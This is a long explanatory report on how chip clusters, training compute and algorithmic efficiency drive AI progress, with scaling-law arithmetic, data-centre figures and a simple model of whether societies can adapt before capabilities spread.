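# How computing power speeds up AI algorithms, and whether societies are ready for the result

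## What is speeding up, and what it would mean to be ready

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the US agency for codebreaking and secure communications, and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use but do not pose an immediate and widespread threat to it. Safer encryption was already available in standards that the US standards institute, NIST (2026), still trusts, but many organisations had not yet switched to it when the discoveries were made.

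AI systems become more capable as companies build larger collections of chips, which do more arithmetic, and as researchers find methods that get more out of the same arithmetic. These gains multiply. A company with ten times the chips and a method that needs a tenth of the arithmetic can do what would have taken a hundred times the chips before. AI systems now help with both kinds of improvement, which is one reason to expect the pace to rise further. Meanwhile, the rest of society can adapt only as fast as it approves budgets, updates software, trains people and passes laws.

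### Algorithms, models and the arithmetic behind them

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can follow, and the choice of procedure can matter more than the speed of the machine. For example, a program that searches an alphabetical list of a million names from the top may have to check every entry. A program that checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats needs at most 20 checks. Switching to the second program can cut the work 50,000-fold, while doubling the computer's speed only halves the time either program takes. Improvements in AI methods are rarely that clean, but they also let a computer do the same task with less computation.

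In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers derived from data, called parameters, and much less on rules a programmer wrote. For example, a model with one parameter might guess the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area by that parameter, initially 1,000 euros per square metre. It guesses 50,000 euros for a flat of 50 square metres, but the flat sold for 150,000, so an automatic rule raises the parameter slightly and moves on to the next sale. After thousands of sales, the parameter settles near the value that gives the smallest errors overall. This adjustment is called training. Inference is the use of the trained model, without changing its parameter, to guess the price of another flat, such as one of 80 square metres.

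The language models behind products such as ChatGPT work on the same principle, with billions of parameters or more. These parameters set the strengths of connections in a neural network, whose layers transform the input one after another. In pretraining, the first and most expensive phase of training, the model mostly practises predicting the next fragment of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, this phase uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with smaller sets of chosen examples and with rewards for good answers.

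All this work is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and the guess about the flat takes one. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to the same assessment, as summarized by a law firm in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. FLOPS, with a final S, is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a machine does per second.

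For most of the past decade, AI capabilities rose mainly because developers spent more on training. More recently, they have also risen because models work longer on each question and write out intermediate steps before answering, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Computing power therefore helps both in training a model and in running it. A model's abilities are also not quite fixed when training ends, since a user who pays for more inference may get results that a cheaper test did not reveal.

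A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability at the time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* sets no fixed threshold in parameters or training compute, and lets the boundary move with technical progress and with the tools and permissions a model has in use. (The NSA also uses the term, though it now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where most others write AI.) Under any such definition, a model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, but it can still do everything it could before. A model that could help someone break into a bank last year still can, and more people probably have a similar one now.

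The fastest way for that to happen is an open-weight release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses the term only for models whose parameters anyone can download and freely modify; developers often keep the training data and other components private. Anyone who downloads such a model gets the result of an expensive training run for little more than the cost of storing it. The developer cannot recall it afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them.

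### From weather forecasts to graphics chips

High-performance computing, in which many processors work on one problem at once, is decades older than today's AI. In weather forecasting, for example, meteorologists divide the atmosphere into boxes and give each processor a block of them. Each processor uses the equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate the state of its boxes a few minutes later, swaps values at the edges with its neighbours, and repeats the process. Smaller boxes give a finer forecast, but halving their width in all three directions produces eight times as many and usually requires shorter time steps, so forecasters can always use a more powerful computer.

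Weapons laboratories were in the same position after the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and they relied on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. *A New Frontier*, a 2022 survey by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists helping to manage the nuclear arsenal as the main mission of El Capitan, a supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Scientists and engineers used such machines to simulate what would have been slow, dangerous or impossible to test in a laboratory, from aircraft designs to the movement of galaxies. Rick Arthur of GE Research, whom ITIF quotes, thinks of them as scientific instruments, like microscopes, because the largest computer available to researchers limits the size of the system they can simulate.

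In 1993 the world's fastest computer did 124 billion operations per second. Frontier, which the Oak Ridge National Laboratory launched in May 2022, did about 1.1 quintillion (1.1 × 10^18), almost nine million times as many. It has 8.7 million cores, the parts of a chip that each carry out their own instructions. At its rated speed, Frontier would need nearly three years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. This somewhat understates how fast it could train a neural network, because the rating is based on the precise 64-bit numbers that scientific simulation depends on. Neural networks can use numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, which chips can process much faster.

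Graphics chips brought this kind of power to neural networks. Engineers had designed them to draw images on a screen, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on millions of pixels at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, which is also simple arithmetic repeated many times, so the chips happened to suit it. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained an image-recognition network on two gaming graphics cards. It won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and within a few years most of the field was using graphics chips.

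Dongarra, Reed and Gannon's *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* describes the older use of big computers as deductive, because simulations calculate outcomes from physical laws, and the newer use as inductive, because neural networks learn patterns from data. Weather forecasters now have both kinds of model. Neural networks trained on 40 years of past weather can predict the next ten days in seconds rather than hours, and they compete with Europe's leading numerical forecasts on standard measures. But they fail on rare, chaotic events such as tornadoes, which fine-grained simulations can predict.

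Scientific computing has also lost its lead. The "AI factories" of the large technology companies are far larger than the fastest machines on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, and Dongarra and colleagues point out that often only a company's own AI teams and a few partners can use its newest chips. This shift probably matters more for readiness than the speed records do. When the largest machines were in national laboratories, governments were well placed to be the first to see what such machines could do. Now governments may depend on companies to tell them, as the US government did in the encryption case.

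### Tools that serve both sides

A tool or finding is dual-use if it can serve both harmful and protective purposes. For example, an AI system that writes working programs for a hospital can also help a criminal write malicious ones. The offence-defence balance describes which side gains more, that is, whether a technology makes it relatively easier to attack or to protect.

Cannon illustrate the balance between attack and defense. High stone walls took cities years to build, but in the fifteenth century heavy guns could bring them down in weeks, which shifted the advantage to attackers. Over the following decades, Italian engineers built low, thick ramparts of packed earth behind masonry, which absorbed the shot and gave defenders back much of the advantage. The guns were dual-use throughout, since defenders mounted them on the new ramparts. The advantage depended on how much each side had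 built by a given date, so a city with old walls remained vulnerable even after a better design existed elsewhere.

### Readiness as a comparison of two times

Readiness means having defences, rules and skills in place before a capability is widely available. It comes down to comparing two lengths of time. The first is how long a society needs to adapt. The second is how long it has, which is the sum of two periods: the warning it gets before the capability first appears in any laboratory, and the diffusion lag, the time between that first appearance and wide availability. A society is ready for a capability if

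*adaptation time < warning + diffusion lag*

If the left side is larger, the difference is a period of exposure, when many people can use the capability but the defences are unfinished.

Suppose that in January 2027 researchers see convincing signs that AI will soon be able to do something dangerous, and defenders immediately start work on a fix that will take 24 months. Six months later, in July 2027, one laboratory has a model that can do it. After a further lag of nine months, in April 2028, the capability is widely available. The defenders have 15 months but need 24, so they finish in January 2029, after nine months of exposure.

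Cutting adaptation time by nine months, getting nine months more warning or lengthening the diffusion lag by nine months would each have closed the gap. A month counts equally in all three, but they change in different ways. Adaptation time depends partly on will and money. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move to new encryption forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). A diffusion lag can collapse overnight if someone steals a model or publishes its parameters.

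Warning is the easiest of the three to misjudge, because it counts only from the day people act on it. If the defenders in the example had spent the first six months waiting for firmer evidence, their exposure would have grown from nine months to fifteen. They might have had good reason to wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Sometimes there is no warning at all, since new capabilities can emerge unpredictably. If a laboratory discovers a capability only when it tests its model, people have only the diffusion lag in which to prepare.

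The inequality is a simplification. It treats society as a single actor with a single deadline, but a large bank might finish in one year what a small hospital cannot finish in five, and attackers can choose the hospital. The lag also depends on what "widely available" means. A well-funded intelligence service may have a capability long before ordinary criminals do, so the lag is shorter against that service. The number of months doesn't measure damage either. Nine months of exposure could be catastrophic if the threat is a new pathogen but only a nuisance if it is better spam. For some capabilities there may be no adequate defence, and extra warning then helps only if people use it to limit the capability's spread. When defences come late, the harm also depends heavily on resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover, which the inequality leaves out.

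In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel (2026) warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. In the terms used here, that means the left side exceeds the right. This may well be true of AI as a whole, but a software company can send out a fix in days while a vaccine takes months at best, so we can conclude little about any particular threat from a general warning.

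All three terms depend on a chain of causes. Chips and electricity provide computing power, which is used to train models and to run the experiments that help researchers find better algorithms. Computing power and algorithms together determine what the best models can do. Those models now help with the research, which speeds up the chain and may shorten the warning. A capability then spreads beyond the first laboratory as rivals repeat the work, costs fall and developers release model parameters. People use it for attack and protection in software, encryption, biology and war. Governments and companies respond by measuring how prepared they are, regulating computing power, slowing development, limiting access or building defences. The effect of a response depends greatly on where in the chain it acts. A limit on chips, if it holds, gives societies more time to prepare for every later threat,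 while a software patch or a vaccine shortens the exposure to just one.

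## How computing clusters turn chips and electricity into trained models

A training run repeats one short procedure, often more than a million times. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, fragments that are usually a few letters long. The chips then run the model on a passage to produce a probability for every token that could come next. For example, a partly trained model might give "Paris" a probability of 25% after "The capital of France is".

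The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Here it is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. A probability of 50% would have given a loss of 0.69, and certainty a loss of zero. Pretraining loss is the average of this number over text the model has not seen. The chips then work backwards from the loss through the layers and calculate, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter were slightly larger. An update rule moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the chips process the next passages. Because one sentence is not representative of language as a whole, the chips in a large run average their results over millions of tokens before each update.

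### Splitting one model across thousands of chips

No single chip could finish such a run in a lifetime, and a large model would not even fit on one. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs about 26 terabytes of memory during training, because each parameter takes about 16 bytes for its own value, its latest adjustment and the running averages that the update rule relies on. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip now used as the unit for comparing AI hardware, has 80 gigabytes, so it takes 320 of them just to store the model.

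Developers therefore divide the work within layers, between layers and by data, usually combining all three methods. Within a layer, each chip holds a slice of the tables of numbers and does the multiplications for that slice. The chips must combine their results before the next layer can start. They do this many times per step, so dividing work within a layer only works over very fast links, usually between chips in the same server or rack.

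Dividing the model between layers needs far less traffic. One group of chips holds the first few layers and passes its results to the group with the next few, as on an assembly line. Later groups sit idle until the first results reach them, so developers send the work through in small portions. Developers can also divide the data by running several complete copies of the model on different text. The copies average their adjustments once per step, which keeps them identical. If each layer of the 1.6-trillion-parameter model occupies 8 chips and the layers are spread across 64 such groups, one copy takes up 512 chips, and a cluster of 100,000 chips has room for 195 copies.

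A chip can reach its advertised speed only if data arrives from memory fast enough, and often it doesn't. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but can fetch only 4.8 trillion bytes per second from its memory, according to Dongarra and colleagues. To run at full speed, it must do about 200 operations for each byte it fetches. This is feasible in training because the chip can apply each parameter it fetches to thousands of tokens. When a model writes an answer for a single user, one token at a time, the chip does only two operations with each parameter before it needs the next one, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write. Moving data within and between chips also uses more energy than the arithmetic does.

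Low-precision numbers save memory and speed up training. An 8-bit number takes half the space of a 16-bit one, so the memory can hold twice as many and the links can carry twice as many in the same time. An H200 also processes them twice as fast. However, low precision causes rounding errors. If a chip stores a parameter to three digits, as 1.00, and the update rule adds 0.0001, the stored value stays at 1.00 and the model stops learning. Developers avoid this by doing most of the multiplication with low-precision numbers while keeping a more precise master copy of the parameters.

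Failures also slow training. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Developers regularly save the model's state so that a failure erases minutes of work rather than weeks.

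### From chips and days to FLOP

Training compute follows from four numbers:

*total FLOP = chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds*

Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100 with 16-bit numbers, and achieves 40% of it. (Meta managed between 38% and 43%.) Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so

*100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP*

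An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The chips alone would need 70 megawatts, and about 150 gigawatt-hours over the whole run.

Another estimate starts from the model. To process one token, the chips multiply each parameter by an incoming number and add the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the layers takes about twice as much, so training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

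*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

By this rule, the 90-day run could train the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 32 trillion tokens. The rule is approximate. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models only that fraction counts.

Real training runs have already used more compute than this example. Our World in Data, which draws on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2026, the highest figure for any model. It also found that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. But about half of these models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so the true record may well be higher.

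### What more computing buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and training compute grow. They advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger models. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that the field had followed this advice too far. Their formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, is

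*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

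DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for a model a quarter of the size trained on nearly five times the data, which needs a similar amount of computing. Hoffmann's team trained that smaller model, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on most tests. Their rule of thumb was about 20 tokens per parameter, which is also the ratio in the 90-day example. Developers have since gone well beyond that ratio, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training.

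The same formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes a hundred times the computing, would shrink the gap to about 0.12. Another hundredfold increase in computing would bring it to 0.06. Each halving takes a hundred times as much computing as the one before, and at growth of 4.3-fold a year, computing takes a little over three years to increase that much.

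The exact constants are uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined the data in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which imply that extra computing is somewhat more useful than first estimated. The constants also reflect the methods of 2022, and better methods lower the loss for the same amount of computing.

Loss is an imperfect measure of ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, it finishes the task in 13% of attempts, and at 99% it finishes in 37%. Halving the error rate nearly triples the success rate, so an improvement that looks small on a graph of loss can still be very valuable to whoever uses the model, including an attacker.

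### Computing after pretraining

Companies now also put a lot of computing into reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A model attempts a mathematical or programming problem many times, an automatic checker marks each attempt, and the update rule makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Since the model produces its own training material, the supply of human text matters less. But the model has to generate every attempt token by token, which is slow for the memory-related reasons described above, and an attempt thousands of tokens long may receive only a single mark, right or wrong.

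The shift has made the link between a model's training compute and its quality less clear. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The analysts expected that GPT-6 would probably reverse this decline, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra matches their prediction. A company can use less compute for one generation by moving to a newer kind of training, but its compute use rises again as it scales that training up.

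Reinforcement learning also trains models to use long reasoning well, which moves part of the compute to inference. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so an answer with 20,000 tokens of working takes about a hundred times as much compute as one of 200 tokens. Across all users, inference overtakes the original training run in total compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on (96 trillion in the 90-day example). Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

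### How fast the hardware is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Josh You and a colleague at Epoch AI in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). That is a 2.5-fold increase each year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips enter the figures.

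The largest sites have grown faster than the total. In August and September 2024, the most powerful site had the peak performance of around 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power has since doubled about every seven months, while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. The difference comes largely from newer chips, which do more arithmetic per watt.

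By power, Colossus 2 in Memphis led with about 946 megawatts until October 19, 2026, when an expansion put Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, ahead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares these figures with San Diego, a city that draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 still has the most computing power, as the site's own page, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), and the changelog *AI data centers updates* (2026) show:

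| Data centre | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI and others) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |

IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 40% to it. Epoch AI often infers IT power from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle leads by only 10%, so the order at the top of the ranking could easily be wrong.

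Colossus 2 could repeat GPT-6 Astra's estimated training run in about 25 days if it did nothing else and ran at 40% of its peak speed. But Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI share the site, and companies need much of their capacity for inference and experiments. A site's size is therefore a better guide to the largest training run its users could do than to their actual training.

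### Why the top supercomputer is not the top AI machine

On paper, public supercomputers are far slower than Colossus 2. LineShine, in Shenzhen, ranks first on the November 2026 TOP500 list with 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second (TOP500, 2026). Colossus 2's H100-equivalents add up to about 1.1 × 10^21, or 500 times as many.

Most of that gap arises because TOP500 measures 64-bit arithmetic, while the H100-equivalents here count 16-bit operations. Nvidia's B200, one of the chips at Colossus 2, is rated at 2,250 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers but only 40 trillion with 64-bit ones. Even if the whole site consisted of B200s, its 64-bit peak would be about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly seven times LineShine's. The true figure is probably lower, since the site also has B300s, in which Nvidia sacrificed most of the 64-bit speed to allow more low-precision work.

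The figures also come from different methods. LineShine's comes from a test its operators ran, in which the whole machine solved one enormous set of equations. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the machine reached about 80% of its theoretical peak. The figure for Colossus 2 is an outside estimate of a peak that no training run comes near.

LineShine's first place is therefore weak evidence of who leads in AI. It has no graphics chips, and it came fourth in a test that is closer to AI work, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in northern China, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The ranking has also become a poor guide to the growth of computing in general, and a government that relied on it alone would think the field was barely growing. 翁 (2026) reported in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that the combined speed of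 all 500 machines rose by just 4.4% in six months, because so much new hardware now goes into AI clusters.

### What could slow the growth

Electricity is the most visible limit. Dongarra and colleagues point out that companies can build a data centre much faster than utilities can add power stations and transmission lines, which need permits and environmental reviews. The power available to a site is therefore often fixed years in advance. Some companies bring their own generators. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

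Plans for the next two years suggest that single sites will grow more slowly. If the record for power at a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 4,000 megawatts by mid-2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts. Companies may still announce larger sites, and they can spread a training run over several sites by giving each its own copies of the model. Links between distant sites are slower, but the copies only need to exchange adjustments once per step or less often.

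Chips are scarce for a different reason. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The chips also need stacks of very fast memory and a special process for joining memory and processor in one package. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon bought more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025. These companies can hardly get more by outbidding other industries, because so little is left, so growth now depends on how fast suppliers build new factories.

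Companies increasingly have to borrow to pay for all of this. In June 2026, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months, according to an analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, they can keep up this pace of spending only by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares, so growth depends on whether lenders and investors still expect AI to pay off.

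It is unclear whether a credit squeeze would slow the construction of data centres much. In August, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Large data centres take up to two years to build, so a squeeze that began in late 2026 would probably affect mainly the sites due to open in 2028. Chips already installed would keep running, and if their owners went bankrupt, the creditors would have good reason to rent them out.

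## How better algorithms get more from the same computing power

A chip's peak speed is fixed, but researchers keep finding methods that get more out of it. If a new training method reaches the same loss with half the FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. The owner of a cluster can then train the same model in half the time, or a better one in the same time. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all such gains since a reference year. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP relative to that year.

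These gains are usually called algorithmic progress, which is a little misleading because they come from data as well as algorithms. Researchers change the network's architecture, the rule that updates its parameters, the balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and the choice of text. Published rates of progress differ partly because they include different sets of these changes.

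### Adding time to a scaling law

The obvious way to measure progress would be to train models of many sizes with the methods of each year and compare how much computing they need. That is expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, relied mostly on results that others had published. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their sizes, their amounts of training data and the losses they reached on standard collections of text. Then they took the Chinchilla scaling law and let both penalties shrink over time:

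*L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b·t)*

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The rates a and b describe how fast better methods shrink the parameter penalty and the data penalty. (The team left E out of its preferred version because it could not estimate it well, which made little difference to the result.)

Shrinking penalties can be converted into saved computing. Suppose α is 0.34 and β is 0.28, the Chinchilla values, and that a is 0.17 and b is 0.14. A year of progress then lowers the parameter penalty by 16%, since e^(−0.17) is about 0.84. With the old methods, a developer would need e^(0.17/0.34), or 1.65 times, as many parameters to get the same reduction. The data penalty falls by 13%, which is equivalent to using 1.65 times as much data. Because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the year's progress is equivalent to 1.65 × 1.65,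 or about 2.7 times, as much computing.

These values of a and b are invented, but the answer is close to the real one. Ho and colleagues found that the computing required for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7-fold a year. People usually round this to 8 months and threefold. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, the slow end compounds to a gain of about 190-fold and the fast end to about 17-million-fold. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023. Computing budgets grew about a millionfold in the same period, so computing contributed more than methods did.

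### Twelvefold growth in effective compute

Training compute has grown a little over fourfold a year. If efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold:

*4 × 3 = 12 per year*

After three years, developers have 64 times as much computing power and methods that are 27 times as efficient, so effective compute is 1,728 times as large. Halving the gap between a model's loss and the floor takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute. At this pace, that increase takes less than two years, compared with more than three from growth in computing power alone.

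More efficient algorithms also help developers who only want to match an existing model. If efficiency triples each year, a result that took 10^26 FLOP would take less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much larger saving for these developers, of 16- to 60-fold a year.

However, the multiplication assumes that a method saves the same proportion of computing in a small run as in a huge one, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Ho and colleagues had doubts about this themselves. They did not observe a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, anywhere in their collection. Developers had also introduced better methods and larger runs at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*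 (2025) reports a search for newer models that matched older ones with less computing, but there were too few suitable models to test whether the gains depended on scale.

Another problem is that developers use different methods at the same date. If those with better methods tend to use less data, a statistical fit will underestimate the effect of extra data and attribute too much improvement to the passage of time. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) gives a first-pass estimate that this overstates the rate of progress by a factor of nine. If the exponential growth rate were one ninth as high, threefold growth a year would become about 13% a year. Anson Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026).

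### Taking the modern language model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the update rule, the way the model keeps track of word order, and the steps that keep its internal numbers in a manageable range. Most of these innovations reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 2.

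The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would have made the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as its pre-2017 predecessor, but the combined changes made it only 7.9 times as efficient. Even after allowing for improvements the team did not test, such as better data, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

Before Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer compares each token directly with all the earlier ones, and in training it does this for the whole passage at once. Nearly all of today's language models are Transformers.

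Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The advantage of a modern Transformer over a 2017-style one, by contrast, hardly changed with size.

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical large run in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction, which also matters more as runs grow, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the other innovations together contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, where two tenfold gains each make up half of a hundredfold gain, the Transformer accounts for 72%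 of the total, and the Transformer and Chinchilla together account for 88%.

On this account, researchers made the decisive change once, in 2017, and its value grew as developers bought more chips. In a model like Ho's, which links efficiency to the calendar, that growth looks like steady invention. The measured rate also depends on the design used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, an efficient design in which only some of the parameters work on each token. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but its rate of progress is zero when compared with ordinary Transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

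The weak point is the extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the team extended the curve by a factor of about 100,000, which Ho calls heroic. A slightly different slope would change the figure of 352 a lot. When the researchers varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the two big changes still made up most of the total. But they had little published guidance on how to scale LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. If the figure of 22,000 is right, their account also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Ho finds the case for scale dependence weighty but not conclusive.

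### Methods that pay off only on large clusters

The effect follows from the shape of the curves. If the loss above the floor is proportional to 1/C^p with the old method and 1/C^q with the new one, where C is training compute, the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(1−p/q). If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If p is 0.08 and q is 0.10, the gain is proportional to C^0.2 and roughly quadruples each time C grows a thousandfold.

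Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the old one in a small test, but twice as efficient in a run a thousand times larger and eight times as efficient in a run a million times larger. A university group that could run only the small test would have good reason to discard it.

Most real differences are much smaller. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a new architecture with an exponent of 0.1168, compared with 0.1113 for the ordinary one. By the same formula, its advantage grows by only about 38% with each thousandfold increase in computing power.

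Small tests can still miss a useful design. Canon layers let neighbouring tokens in a network exchange information, and they add little computation. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, had shown no clear benefit. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison with at least ten times as many tokens and better text, and Transformers with Canon layers beat matched Transformers without them every time. The researchers could not tell whether the extra tokens or the better text made the difference. By their figures, one of the small runs takes about 700 hours on a single H200 chip, or less than four days on a server with eight of them. An 8-billion-parameter run on a trillion tokens would take the same server seven months.

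According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Josephson concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing to find and validate. Companies with large clusters therefore get more out of methods that everyone knows and are the first to learn which new ones work.

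### What the headline rates mix together

Steven Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the usual rates combine several things that behave differently. He credits improvements to the learning algorithm itself with perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, on top of the Transformer, or only about 30% a year. He raised this estimate from three- to fivefold after readers of an earlier version listed innovations that Gundlach's team had not tested.

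Byrnes puts the work of fitting a method to particular chips in a separate category because its gains are limited, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's speed. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of peak speed and then buys more. The chips now have to exchange more data, so the share drops to 40%, and engineers eventually bring it back to 60%. If the company records this recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplies it by the growth in chips, it counts the same computing twice. Byrnes suspects that double counting inflated a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of algorithmic gains of about fourfold a year. Published shares collected by one of Byrnes's readers are consistent with a ceiling, at 30% in 2019, 46% in 2022 and about 40% for Llama 3 in 2024.

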